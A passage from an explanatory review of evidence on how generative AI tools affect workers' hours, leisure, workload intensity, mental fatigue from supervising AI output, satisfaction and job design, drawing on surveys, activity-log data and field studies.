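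The surveys also measured leisure differently. Danish workers had to say what they did with the time they saved, and some may not have wanted to admit to taking breaks. Korean workers reported their total hours and their hours of actual work separately, so Suh and Oh could estimate leisure without asking about it directly.

Merola and colleagues, who summarise and update *AI and jobs*, a longer review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), report that workers spend the time AI saves mainly on leisure and other tasks. The evidence for other tasks is broader, since the leisure result rests largely on the Korean survey.

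Nobody has shown that employers gained much output from the time workers saved. In Korea, the time workers saved was almost unrelated to the change in their output (a correlation of 0.008), though everyone's output could still have risen by a similar amount. The Danish data on firms' revenue stop in 2022, too early to show any gain. Merola and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of their firms used AI, and more than 80% of those firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years.

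### New work created by AI

Some of the saved time goes into work that AI created. At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. The share was about 17% at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained people to use them.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked people to describe their new tasks. Of the AI-related ones, about 42% involved producing new content (such as drafts and ideas), 35% involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. If each person had one new task, at most about 6% of users at the more active workplaces had a new checking or compliance task (0.17 × 0.35). Many more people check their own drafts, but they may not count that as a new task.

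AI can also create work for people who don't use it and so don't save any time with it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

### Longer days

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) links exposure to AI with longer working hours. It uses the American Time Use Survey, in which each participant describes one day in 15-minute steps, and measures each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT's launch, weekly work time rose by 3.75 hours more in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure than in those at the 25th.

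It is hard to believe that chatbots alone caused this. The data end in 2023, when chatbots were still new to most workplaces. The sample averages only about 6,200 people a year, and Jiang and colleagues multiply each person's single day by seven. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* links exposure to only about 12 extra minutes of work a week. The two studies define exposure differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the smaller one is easier to reconcile with the Danish records.

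The possible reasons for longer hours that Jiang and colleagues examine are more useful than their exact estimate. When AI makes an hour of work more valuable, people may choose to work more, and hourly pay was higher in occupations more exposed to AI. Employers can also use AI to monitor their staff. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more in those with greater exposure to AI monitoring tools after the pandemic moved work online in 2020.

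Bargaining power also seems to matter. Hours rose most where a few employers dominated hiring, and where companies faced stiff competition and had to pass their gains on to customers. Workers there could become more productive and still have little power to ask for higher pay or a shorter day. Jiang and colleagues also report lower job satisfaction, linked to work-life balance, which makes it less likely that people preferred longer hours.

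### Busier days

Computer logs appear to show much larger increases in workload. ActivTrak (2026), which sells software for tracking activity at work, compared 10,584 people's behaviour in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. Burleigh (2026) reports in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* that the increases across all categories ranged from 27% to 346%. The average session of uninterrupted work became 9% shorter.

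These increases can't apply to the whole working day. If every activity took at least 27% longer, an eight-hour day would last more than ten hours. Across the 163,638 employees in ActivTrak's wider dataset, the average workday became 2% shorter between 2023 and 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *ActivTrak 2026 Report* (2026). The categories may leave out a lot of work, or the software may have recorded some people's activity incompletely before they adopted AI. People may also start using AI when they get a bigger job or a busy project, which would increase their email anyway. The fall in uninterrupted work is more plausible because it is modest, but AI may not have caused that either.

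Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the change at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Their study ran from April to December 2025, according to heise online's *Study*. Ye regularly observed people at work and conducted more than 40 interviews.

In an interview with Counts, Ye describes three ways AI intensified work. People took on tasks that someone else used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so their natural breaks disappeared. They also worked on several things at once, sometimes running multiple agents while they attended a meeting.

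ITPro reports that the company offered AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. Many employees found the extra work exciting at first. Looking back over a longer period, some described feeling busier, more stretched and less able to disconnect. Ye worries that managers will come to expect the extra work that employees first took on voluntarily.

Her account is valuable because a survey might have recorded only the excitement. But it covers one technology company, and the research is still in progress. Ranganathan and Ye also had no similar company without AI for comparison, so they can't tell how much busier people would have become anyway.

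### How leisure and intensification can both be real

Averages can hide opposite changes. Suppose 90 workers each use AI to work 20 minutes less a week, while ten enthusiasts each work three hours more. The first group gains a total of 30 hours of free time and the second loses 30, so average hours don't change. A national study would therefore find no effect, even though a study of the enthusiasts would find overwork.

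The Korean survey represents the whole workforce, and about half of the AI users in it saved little or no time. Ranganathan and Ye instead studied a technology company where everyone had access to AI and some people ran several agents. Heavy users may also be ambitious people who would have worked in the evenings anyway.

Employers influence how workers use any time AI saves. A worker with a fixed daily quota can finish early and rest, unless the boss raises the target. Even without an order, people may work more if their colleagues do or if their employer counts AI use in performance reviews. *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that some employers now do this.

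Recorded hours also miss part of the change. Danish payroll records may not include prompts sent from home outside working hours, and they don't show how tiring the work was. If a worker spends 40 minutes on difficult review instead of easy formatting, the day is harder but the recorded hours stay the same.

### Is supervising AI more tiring than using it?

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. Axios reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it "beyond one's cognitive capacity". The researchers called this "AI brain fry" in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

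The 14% includes anyone who had felt this at least once, so the share who feel it in a typical week is probably lower. Respondents also had to judge whether AI was the cause, and someone exhausted by a bad month at work could easily blame the tool they were using.

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that people whose AI work required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose AI work required less. Reading and interpreting AI text counted as high oversight, but having an agent complete administrative tasks did not.

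People who used AI to eliminate repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, according to *AI Brain Fry* in The Work Forward, a newsletter whose writer advises BCG. Burnout is a longer-lasting state of stress and exhaustion, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for mental fatigue. Still, the pattern makes sense, because removing a dull task reduces effort, while supervising AI replaces one kind of effort with another.

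The survey can't prove that supervising AI causes brain fry. People with difficult, high-stakes jobs probably have to supervise AI more closely, and their jobs would be tiring even without AI. ITPro reports that brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26%. Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, suggests that marketers find it hard to tell when their work is good enough to stop.

Tired checkers may also miss more errors. People who reported brain fry reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to Allwork.Space (2026). These are only the errors they noticed and remembered, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. A short test with planted errors, given at the start and end of a day of reviewing, would measure the difference more reliably.

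Brain fry is also linked to plans to quit, but it can't yet account for many resignations. Among people who reported it, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. Even if brain fry caused that entire gap, it would add only about 1.3 people planning to leave for every 100 AI users (14% of users × 9 percentage points). Losing even a few people could still hurt a company, because those most at risk include some of its most enthusiastic and capable AI users.

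### Satisfaction and motivation

People mostly liked working with AI in short experiments such as Noy and Zhang's study and *The Cybernetic Teammate*, but these lasted a day at most.

A longer experiment followed 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Innovative Human Capital's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* attributes it to Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram, Biemann and Puranam. They randomly gave some teams an AI assistant that could draw on the company's knowledge, while the others worked as usual. After three months, people with the assistant had more connections with colleagues and shared knowledge more often. Generalists, such as sales staff, had the largest increase in the number of projects they carried out, while specialists became more central to the exchange of knowledge.

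HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) reports that satisfaction rose too, but gives no figure, so the improvement could be trivial or substantial. The change in specialists' work could be good or bad for them. An expert may enjoy being the person everyone consults, but not if there are too many questions to answer.

In the Korean survey, people who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output hadn't changed. On a scale from −5 to +5, each percentage point of time saved was associated with an improvement of 0.039 points. For the average saving of 3.8%, that is only about 0.15 points. People who like AI may exaggerate the time it saves them and how much happier it makes them.

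Much less is known about motivation once AI help ends. The short online experiments by Liu and colleagues offer only weak evidence that people become less persistent. Many programmers in METR's second trial didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. That could mean that the tools make work more enjoyable, or that people now enjoy unaided work less than they used to. A fair test would measure how much they enjoyed unaided work before they ever had AI. Losing interest in unaided work might not matter much to someone who always has the tool, but it would matter to a junior employee who still needs to practise without it.

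### Designing the job

Whether an AI tool makes a job better or worse depends on which tasks it takes over. A designer is better off if it takes over the paperwork but worse off if it takes over the designing and leaves the paperwork, even if it saves five hours either way. Armstrong and Shah advise companies to start with bottlenecks that both workers and managers want to remove. Some companies they studied instead used AI on tasks that workers enjoyed and valued, which created resistance.

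Armstrong and Shah also found companies using AI to let one person take on a project that once needed several specialists. This may save money, but it can widen a job in the way Ye describes. Armstrong and Shah recommend keeping some teamwork even where AI makes it unnecessary, because colleagues also provide mentoring and trust. They also advise designing software screens that help users understand what the AI is doing and why, without overloading them.

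One of their suggestions, which Yin and colleagues also make, is to plant errors and reward vigilant workers. This could improve accuracy but make a tiring job more tiring, so an employer who tries it should probably also shorten review sessions.

Support from managers may reduce strain too. In the BCG survey, workers whose managers answered their questions about AI had 15% less mental fatigue, while those who had to work out AI alone had 5% more. Good managers probably reduce fatigue in many other ways, so their help with AI may explain only part of the difference. Armstrong and Shah haven't tested their lessons by comparing redesigned jobs with unchanged ones.

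More AI use isn't always a sensible target for managers. ActivTrak's chief executive warns in Fortune (2026) that pushing everyone to the deepest level of use may lock them into habits that do more harm than good. In the company's data, 82% of employees who adopted AI kept using it.

### Gains for most, costs for the checkers

The case that AI helps workers rests on better experiments than the opposing case. People randomly given AI usually finished sooner and often enjoyed the work more. The customer support study also suggested that AI can make a job more pleasant. The Danish records show no sign that AI users earned less as a result.

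The case that AI harms workers relies more on observation, but it covers problems that a one-day experiment would miss. Ranganathan and Ye saw enthusiasm turn into strain over months, and BCG's respondents linked fatigue to close supervision. If workers slowly lose their breaks or face higher targets, a short experiment will record only the benefits. Any loss of skill would also take time to appear.

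The average user has probably gained a little so far, but that average is a poor guide to how the people who do most of the checking have fared. Suppose nine people in a team each save two hours a week on drafts, while the tenth spends an extra six hours, most of a working day, reviewing them. The team saves 12 hours a week, or 1.2 per person, and nine of the ten would say in a survey that AI helps them.

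Many workplaces have someone in this position, such as a manager who reads a whole team's reports or a senior programmer who reviews everyone's code. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the load per reviewer also doubled. The employer could share the gain with the reviewer by reducing their other duties or rotating the job, but it first has to count the hours that reviewing takes.

A technology firm randomly gave AI tools to some of its sales and support staff in 2024 and 2025, in a trial covering thousands of employees. Bloom and Moore (2026) plan to report in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* how satisfied these employees were and how many left. The results may not apply to people who review colleagues' drafts or supervise AI agents all day, because many of the tools suggest what to say during calls. A company could study those reviewers and supervisors by randomly varying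 how many hours of review each person does per week, then comparing fatigue, missed errors and resignations after six months.
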